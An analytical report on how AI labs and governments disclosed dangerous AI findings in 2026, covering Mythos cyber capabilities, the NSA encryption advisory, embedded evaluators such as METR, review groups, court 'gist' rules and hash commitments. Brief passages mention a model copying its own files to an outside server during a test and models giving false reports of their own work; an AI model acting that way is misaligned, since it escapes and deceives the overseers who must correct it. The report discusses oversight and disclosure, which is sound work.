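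Less than four months later, OpenAI issued its own warning about Astra. It released the model only two days after confirming that Astra had reached the critical threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested it might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Altman's criticism of Anthropic could therefore also apply to OpenAI.

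The publicity helped Anthropic. Insurance Journal concluded that Anthropic's presentation of Mythos had increased both the perceived threat and the company's stature. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that major companies and governments were clamouring for access to Mythos and its rivals. Other parts of the government still wanted the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

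#### What caution cost

However, both companies gave something up to act on their warnings. Anthropic did not sell general access to Mythos Preview, and two months passed before it released Fable 5 to the public. It had also offered Project Glasswing's participants $100 million of free use, the same figure as in Altman's joke, and it donated $4 million to open-source software organisations. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

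These costs are real, but they do not settle the question. Anthropic planned to charge participants once the free use ran out. Insurance Journal reported that Mythos's heavy computing needs limited who could use it, so Anthropic may have been unable to serve everyone anyway. OpenAI put no dollar figure on its delays. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might have been worth more to them than a few weeks of sales.

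#### What outsiders found

Independent tests are better evidence of danger than the companies' spending, because a company can spend heavily on a danger it has exaggerated. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. Mythos later became the first model to complete all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

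*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the debate had often confused. One is turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

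The evidence was weaker for the other skill, finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also started spending much more on the search, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

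Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos family's hacking abilities "aren't just hype". Some critics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos and to tests so easy that they couldn't distinguish the two models.

Anthropic's warning was mostly sound, but its most striking evidence, the thousands of flaws, supported the less certain half of its claim. The evidence of a leap in the model's ability to build attacks was stronger and could have come first. A sceptic could also fairly object that the announcement included the price participants would eventually pay. A lab that wants people to believe a warning should publish prices and product news separately.

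The objection is much less convincing for the other two cases. In June Anthropic insisted that the danger was small, which is the opposite of using fear to sell a model. And a company has little reason to want a model that gives false reports of its own work, though it might pay for one that can find flaws in almost any software.

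## How can an announcement reveal what it leaves out?

In September 2026 OpenAI did not say where Astra had found two new software flaws, but it named the test Astra was taking, so readers could guess the location. Outsiders can often work out a secret by asking why a lab said one thing instead of another. A lab therefore has to consider what readers will infer from an announcement as well as what it states.

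### How much an announcement should change people's minds

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that a lab has found a way to break a common kind of encryption. Call this discovery X. The lab then announces that it has "paused a model because of a discovery that affects systems outside the company". Outsiders think a lab that had found X would say this with probability 0.8, and a lab that had not would say it with probability 0.1, because it might have found something else. Their new belief should be:

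(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

Among 1,000 imaginary labs, 50 have found X, and 40 of those make the announcement. Of the 950 that have not found X, 95 also make it. So 40 of the 135 labs that make the announcement, or about 30%, have found X.

The lab could instead say that it has "paused a model for a security review", which would also be true after a stolen password or a badly configured server. If 40% of the 950 labs without X would say this, they would account for 380 of the 420 labs saying it. Only the other 40 have found X, so belief that the lab has found X rises to about 10%.

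Broad wording works only if the lab uses it in ordinary cases too. If the lab normally explains password thefts in detail but becomes vague once a year, people will notice. Broad wording also works less well once people are suspicious.

| Belief before the announcement | After the specific wording | After the broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 89% | 67% |

Several small clues can reveal as much as one specific announcement. Three independent clues, each twice as likely if the lab has found X than if it hasn't, would raise a reader's belief that it has from 5% to 30%, just as the single specific announcement did. A lab that checks each sentence separately can miss this combined effect, especially if its partners and regulators are also making statements. The clues must be independent, so reports in two newspapers that rely on the same anonymous source count as only one.

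### Why denying false rumours is risky

If a lab denies every false rumour, people will learn to treat "no comment" as confirmation. Even denying only some false rumours makes "no comment" revealing. Suppose again that outsiders give a rumour a 5% chance of being true. If the lab denies nine in ten false rumours, "no comment" should raise their belief to about 34%. If it denies half of them, belief should rise to about 10%. If it never denies any, belief should stay at 5%.

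Labs are tempted to deny false rumours because a denial helps them immediately and the harm comes later. In August 2026, OpenAI volunteered that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI says nothing about another model after a future attack, people may suspect that model. The denial was probably still worthwhile, because OpenAI would have had to admit Astra's involvement if the rumour had been true. A lab can safely deny false rumours on any subject where it would also be willing to confirm true ones.

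### Refusing to answer every time

On other subjects, the lab can refuse to answer even when it has nothing to hide. Intelligence agencies have done this for decades. In the 1970s the CIA used a ship called the Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine, while pretending the ship was mining the seabed. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's attempts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. It protects a secret only if the agency gives the same answer when it has no records.

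The computer scientists Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim studied a similar problem in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Suppose a salary database answers questions about groups but refuses whenever the answer would reveal one person's pay. Someone asks for the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla and learns that it is $90,000. Then they ask for the highest salary among just Ana and Ben.

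Suppose a database refuses any question whose answer would reveal one person's salary. A user knows that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla is $90,000, and asks for the highest between Ana and Ben. If that is also $90,000, the database can answer, because nobody can tell whether Ana or Ben earns it. If it is lower, Carla must earn $90,000, so the database refuses. But anyone who knows how the database works can deduce Carla's salary from the refusal.

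The solution is to refuse the second question whatever the true answer is. To be safe, a refusal must depend only on the questions and the database's earlier answers, which the person asking already knows, and not on the secret. That person could then have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing new from it.

An AI lab should decide whether to withhold an answer based only on the subject of the question. It would say, "We do not comment on whether our models have found weaknesses in encryption that people are using," even in years when its models had found none.

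This policy prevents the lab from calming people when a frightening rumour is false. It also fails if one informed person breaks it, or if the lab's behaviour gives the answer away. For example, observers can infer a good deal if a lab repeats its usual statement while hurriedly replacing all its own encryption.

A uniform refusal also cannot warn anyone. If people need to protect themselves, someone has to tell them how, and good advice usually depends on what the danger is. The US government and several AI labs faced this problem in December 2026.

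### The encryption warnings of 2 December 2026

Most encryption that protects websites, messages and payments relies on very hard mathematical problems. The two most common kinds are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic curve cryptography, which does the same job with shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST published new "post-quantum" standards in 2024, and organisations have been slowly adopting them.

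*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the US government about encryption since the summer. They had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

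On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement for a wider audience that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

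That phrase was ambiguous because it could also describe a threat that is immediate but not widespread. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agencies did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries. Anthropic had published research on a different kind of encryption two days earlier, and at first outsiders could not tell whether the warning was about that.

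Eight companies endorsed the government's advice that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They gave no details either, but Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said on X that Cloudflare had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice, which covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". According to *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026), he suggested in a post he later deleted that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Elon Musk also amplified the fears before trying to calm them.

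Prince soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The security specialist Adam Shostack found those guidelines "not very clear" either. His *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026) recommends several attempts to interpret them.

### How experts guessed the target

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, published the most widely cited interpretation of the advisory within hours. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256, a NIST-approved curve that much of the internet uses. Valsorda had no inside information. He reached this conclusion by comparing the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for with those it still allowed.

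| What the NSA did | What Valsorda inferred | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521 | The 256-bit curves are in trouble | The NSA had not approved the smaller curves for these networks anyway |
| Accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes | The discovery does not break them, at least yet | Both were already on an older approved list |
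| Accepted a "hybrid" of old and new encryption, which it had previously discouraged | The NSA is in a great hurry | A June executive order had already called for a faster transition |
| Credited AI companies and mentioned no advance in quantum computers | The attack works on ordinary computers | The NSA might keep an advance in quantum computers secret |

The alternative explanation in the first row matters because the NSA might have published much the same list whatever the AI companies had found. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the agency had not said that any of the listed algorithms were broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems. The list was likely under either explanation, so on its own it should not have changed anyone's mind much.

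The NSA's change of position on hybrids is better evidence, because an agency has less reason to reverse its advice when nothing has happened. But it is evidence of urgency, and little evidence of which algorithm is weak. Valsorda's conclusion depends on all the clues together.

Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, read the clues in a similar way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He inferred that an AI system had probably found a method roughly good enough to threaten some elliptic curves. He thought AI had probably made no progress on factoring, because the NSA still accepted RSA. He also noted that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years, so it worries more than most people need to about spies who store encrypted messages now to read them decades later.

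Other people then added clues. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. They may call a cipher broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, was more open than the American agencies. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. The centre also said that the discovery concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's published research.

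As of 8 December, neither the US government nor the labs had publicly confirmed which algorithms were affected. Valsorda may be right, but his argument is an inference, and Schneier's source is anonymous.

### How much of bitcoin's fall did the warnings cause?

Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns each coin, so investors had reason to worry. On Thursday 3 December the price fell about 13% and touched $50,926, its lowest since August 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment company CoinShares, attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about encryption. Sabin reported that the whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours.

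By early Saturday, Bitcoin's price had fallen further, to below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

The warnings explain only part of that halving. The figures imply that bitcoin was worth about $82,000 on 4 November and about $60,000 just before Thursday's fall, so slightly more than half of the loss came before that fall. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, cites other causes, including a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about American regulation, and expectations of tighter policy from the Federal Reserve. Sabin's larger figure, a fall of more than 40% since 4 September, covers three months, nearly all of them before the warnings.

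The sharp fall on 3 December is the best evidence that the warnings moved the market. Still, some investors may have sold a few days before the warnings because of rumours about encryption, and some of the later selling may have been unrelated to encryption. By 7 December, the price had partly recovered to about $46,700, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Say Recent AI Advances Pose No Immediate Widespread Threat* (2026).

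### The reported request to pause research

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). At that point neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

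Reuters reported on 6 December that Google had also stopped. Its sources said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November. VandeHei, also writing on 6 December, was less sure that all the labs had complied.

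The NSA was also considering rules for future work that could require researchers to hold security clearances, limit commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reported on 7 December that major companies and independent experts thought controls on research would harm national security.

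On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This doesn't rule out a pause, because an agency could ask three labs to stop one narrow kind of research without slowing AI in general. Now that the NSA has disputed this report, silence about the next one is more likely to look like confirmation.

If the labs did pause, the pause was a clue. A lab might stop all its research for many reasons, but if it stops only its work on encryption, it has probably found something about encryption. OpenAI's reported pause came two days before the government's first public statement, so anyone who had read about the pause already had a reason to be suspicious.

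### What Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December

The two labs did not give their own account until Saturday 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) published their joint statement. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had "always existed". They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers.

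The labs did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. This was the most persuasive part of the statement, because the work is expensive and the labs would have less reason to hurry if they thought the danger was remote. The promise gave other organisations a sense of the problem's urgency without telling attackers how to exploit it.

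Ruling things out helps defenders, but it also narrows the search for attackers. A reader of the statement could cross off the post-quantum standards and ordinary programming mistakes, which leaves the older mathematical methods, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. The labs were still right to say the new standards were unaffected, because doubts about those standards might have led people to delay the upgrade that would protect them.

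The labs could have been more open about timing. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" but did not even give the month, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

They also did not mention the reported pause. The statement says "We test our models' cryptographic capabilities", in the present tense, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the research was continuing, but if Reuters' sources were right, it had mostly stopped. The labs may have agreed not to discuss the pause, but they still should not have described the work as if nothing had changed.

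### Did secrecy make things worse?

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption without enough planning or testing, which costs more and can take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. By his account, the people who know the facts are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they talk.

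Soghoian is especially critical of NIST, which sets the civilian standards. In a statement late on 3 December, NIST (2026) urged organisations to upgrade quickly and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But it tied that confidence to Anthropic's published research, and did not name any algorithms or mention the private findings that had prompted the panic.

Sabin worries that people will take the next warning less seriously. The evidence from tornado warnings is mixed on whether false alarms have that effect. The discovery behind this warning was real, but many people expected a catastrophe within days and may wrongly remember the warning as a false alarm.

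#### The case for withholding the method

The critics' complaints are mostly about missing advice and context. Almost nobody needs to know how the attack works to replace the encryption, but an attacker would find those details extremely useful. Repairs are also slow. The June executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. If the labs had published the method, attackers could have used it for years before everyone upgraded, and upgrading can't protect messages that a spy has already copied.

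VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. He also thought the government and the companies had handled a difficult problem well by giving people a safe course of action while keeping the details secret.

The method may not stay secret until the repairs are finished. Two labs found the weaknesses separately within months, so a third could probably do the same. That is a reason to keep the method secret but still upgrade quickly, in case someone else finds it.

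#### Should the government have named the algorithms?

Whether to name the affected algorithms is a harder question than whether to publish the method. A foreign lab with a strong model would benefit from knowing where to look. But defenders also need to know which algorithms are affected, because they must decide what to replace first and what to use in the meantime. Prince advised assuming that RSA was affected. Valsorda thought RSA might be an acceptable substitute for a few systems that could not yet use the new standards. An engineer who followed Prince's advice might have ruled out a safe option.

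If Valsorda guessed correctly, the NSA's vagueness hid the target mainly from the people who needed to protect themselves. Foreign intelligence services employ cryptographers who can read the guidance as skilfully as he did, but a hospital's IT manager probably cannot.

The government had two more consistent options. It could have named the weak algorithms and withheld only the method. Or it could have told everyone to replace all of the older encryption as fast as possible, without suggesting that some of it was safer. The second option would have revealed less, but it would not have helped organisations that need a temporary fix. Once the NSA had decided to recommend particular substitutes, refusing to name the algorithms they replaced probably protected little, though only someone who knows how hard the attack is to rediscover can be sure.

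The NSA could also have hidden its reasons better by citing only the executive order and the threat from quantum computers. Both were real, and the announcement would have seemed routine. But it would have misled people about why the matter had become urgent, and would have looked much worse when the truth came out.

#### Who caused the panic?

Some of the most alarming claims came from people who had chosen to speak, so secrecy alone does not explain the panic. Prince knew enough to be believed, but he could not share the evidence others needed to check his claims. His posts, the NSA's guidance and the joint statement each suggested a different level of danger. Zack Korman, who runs a security start-up, told Sabin that similar contradictions during a natural disaster would cause "chaos". Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the advisories and that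 the upgrade was a strategic priority, not an emergency.

The agencies and companies could have avoided some of this by publishing one fuller statement on 2 December. Most of what the labs said three days later was already safe to publish, including that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that Anthropic's papers were unrelated. The statement could also have defined "not immediate", for instance by saying whether an attack was expected to be practical within months or years.

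A clearer statement would not have satisfied everyone. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and asks whether the agency knew about the weaknesses before the AI companies found them. An agency that breaks codes can benefit when others use weak ones, so its assurance that there is no immediate threat is hard to accept without independent evidence.

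## How can outsiders check a reason they are not allowed to see?

In December 2026 the NSA assured people that newly found weaknesses in encryption posed no immediate and widespread threat, but most cryptographers could not examine the evidence. An AI lab that halts a model for a secret reason asks for similar trust. It can earn some of it by showing the evidence to independent reviewers or a standing group of experts. It can also summarise the evidence for the people affected, or publish a code that others can later use to confirm that it has not rewritten the secret document.

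### Reviewers with access inside the lab

An attestation is a public statement by an independent reviewer who has seen the withheld evidence, saying whether it supports the lab's decision. A good procedure has five steps:

1. The lab and the reviewer agree in advance what the reviewer may see and what the lab may cut.
2. The reviewer examines the evidence and questions the people who produced it.
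3. The reviewer writes a report.
4. The lab marks the passages it wants to remove and gives its reasons.
5. The reviewer publishes the rest and says whether the missing passages matter to the conclusion.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

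| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor |
| What the lab can cut or delay | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |
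| What reviewers can say about the limits | Whether they think a redaction is justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Сизов (2026) gives the terms for METR in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, which quotes Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the other arrangement.

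Anthropic does not pay METR. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's assessors are more varied. One of them, Goodfire, is a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in it in 2025. Each assessor should therefore state in its report who paid for the work and who owns a share of the assessor.

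Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

An outside assessment with a narrow scope is a particular problem when a lab suddenly halts a model, because the assessors may be reviewing a different risk. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If OpenAI halted a model because of its hacking ability, Transluce might have no right to see the evidence.

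#### What METR could and could not publish

METR published its first report under the new terms on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI to do the research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

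Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called the missing information highly commercially sensitive and said it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic mainly wants to keep the information from its competitors, though it can argue that faster progress elsewhere is itself dangerous. The information is closer to a trade secret than to a method of attack, and the company should label it that way.

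Four companies had let METR examine them earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The contrast suggests that deeper access may not lead to fuller publication, because the lab will want to cut more from the report of a reviewer who has seen more secrets.

METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and a true figure above two was considered plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly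 two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But it also disagrees with Anthropic about a threshold, considering it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lab that cites thresholds when it announces halts needs a reviewer who can publicly dispute whether it has crossed one, because otherwise the lab could avoid a halt by deciding that it had not.

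#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

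Gyges published this criticism in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The ban on vetoes and the lack of payment address part of it, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in November addresses a little more. But Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, which makes METR sound more independent than it is. A bank examiner works for a government agency, and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, though it would have to do so publicly.

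A second reviewer could make readers less dependent on METR's word. The AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the unredacted report and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. It would be an imperfect choice because it also helps fund METR.

### A standing group of experts

Some findings are so specialised that a general reviewer cannot judge them. Experts in the field can form a review group in advance. A lab then sends the group a finding in confidence, and the members check it and publish their own assessment when the lab makes its announcement.

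The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) did this in November 2026. Its 21 members come from universities and companies but serve in a personal capacity. CIRG says they advise on how to disclose a break in encryption and communicate with the people affected. On 16 November, Anthropic gave several members draft papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use a structured kind of lattice. On 30 November, Anthropic published the papers and the group published its verdict.

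The main result was a new attack that needs a quantum computer. In one version, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block. The standards use *n* = 256. A reader who ignored the constants the formula leaves out might calculate 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps and conclude that the attack seriously threatened the standards.

The constants are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks are much faster but still far from practical. CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, but it expected researchers to improve the attack soon and urged NIST to standardise more alternatives.

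Outsiders could check this conclusion because the papers were public. A day later, Ryan (2026) agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography. The group would face a harder test with a finding like the undisclosed encryption weaknesses that the government warned about two days later, because nobody outside could correct its mistakes.

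Independent reviewers are hard to find here too, because few people understand the subject and many of them helped develop it. One member of the group, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, co-designed the schemes behind both standards under review. The group called for alternatives, even less efficient ones, which is some evidence that its members were not simply defending their own work.

#### The launch that started rumours

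The group became widely known on Sunday 29 November, a day before it made any statement. The only plan its website mentioned was a "forthcoming statement". Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, posted a link on X. Kanchwala's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* cites a report that the post had 1.9 million views by midday, and that some users guessed Anthropic was about to announce a major finding.

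The timing was bad because the Guardian had reported the day before that AI labs were rumoured to have made important discoveries about encryption. Weis replied that the group was independent and that the post was not a hint, but Anthropic did not answer Otto's questions (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Otto also noted that the website did not explain how the group chose incidents or how it would publish its findings.

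Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the group but finds it ironic that a body formed to give measured advice added to the speculation. The people who speculated were partly right, since Anthropic published a cryptographic result the next day, but they were wrong about how serious it was. For a day, nobody in a position to know would tell them that.

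A group that had existed for a year and published every few months would have attracted less attention. If a group has to launch during an incident, it should publish its rules and its first statement together. In this case, that would have meant waiting one day.

### The summary that courts require

Governments often rely on secret evidence in court, so judges have had to decide how much of it the other side must see. Their rulings suggest a minimum level of disclosure that a lab could adopt.

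The leading US case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, close to airspace that the US Navy uses for training. CFIUS, a government committee that reviews foreign investments, decided that the purchase threatened national security, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither the committee nor the president showed Ralls any evidence.

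A federal appeals court ruled that this was unconstitutional. Before the government took its property, Ralls had a right to know about the decision, to see "the unclassified evidence on which the official actor relied", and to respond. The government could keep the classified evidence secret. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, and Ralls later settled.

This rule's weakness is that it depends on how officials have labelled the evidence. If everything important is classified, the unclassified part may explain very little. A lab that copied the rule could avoid explaining its decisions even more easily, because it decides for itself which of its documents are hazardous.

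English law has a stricter test for some cases. *AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned control orders, which the government used to impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. A suspect's own lawyers could not see the secret evidence. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, could see and challenge it, but normally could not discuss it with the suspect.

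The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed a recent European ruling and held that special advocates were not enough. The suspect must know enough about the allegations to give lawyers effective instructions. The government can withhold its sources and the details of the evidence, but it must disclose this minimum, called the gist. If the suspect sees only general assertions and the case rests decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair, however convincing that evidence is.

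In practice, the government proposes a gist, the special advocate asks for more, and a judge who has read everything decides whether it tells the suspect enough to respond. If the government will not disclose enough, it has to stop relying on the secret evidence. After *AF (No 3)*, it dropped the control orders on two of the three suspects instead of telling them more.

| Accusation against an executive | Could the executive answer it? |
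|---|---|
| "You were not candid with the board" | No, because it does not identify any statement |
| "In March you told the board that a model had passed a safety review, and it had not" | Yes, by producing the review or explaining the mistake |
| The same accusation, with the names of the employees who reported it | Yes, but the names add little and expose the employees |

OpenAI's board gave the first kind of reason in 2023. The second kind would satisfy the test in *AF (No 3)* and still protect the sources. It also works when a lab halts a model. Engineers can't point out an error if they hear only that "your model is unsafe", but if they hear that "the model copied its own files to an outside server during a test on 4 May", they can check whether the server was really outside.

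English courts do not require a gist in every case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance brought a discrimination claim, and the Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a gist. A dismissed executive is more like Tariq than like a suspect under curfew, so a court might accept less than a gist. The American and English rules also protect the person affected by a decision, not the public. A lab that wants the public's trust would have to publish the gist voluntarily, and nobody with a judge's powers would check that it was fair. An embedded reviewer could do some of that checking by comparing the gist with the full evidence.

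### Hash commitments

A lab can prove that it has not changed its story without showing the story to anyone. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. A tiny change to the file produces a completely different code, and with a good function nobody knows how to find two files that share one. The procedure is simple:

1. Write the document and add a long random string to the end.
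2. Run the whole file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which gives a code of 64 characters.
3. Publish the code with the date, somewhere the lab cannot edit it later.
4. Keep the document and the random string safe.
5. When the danger has passed, publish both, so that anyone can compute the code and compare it.

The random string stops an attacker from guessing the document's contents. Suppose the document contains only "The weak algorithm is" followed by a name. An attacker could write out that sentence for each of 50 likely algorithms, compute the 50 codes and look for a match. If the lab adds 256 random bits, the attacker would also have to guess those, which is impossible in practice.

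In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of unfixed flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and promised to reveal the descriptions once the flaws were fixed. If the descriptions match the hashes, readers will know that Anthropic had them in April and has not changed them since.

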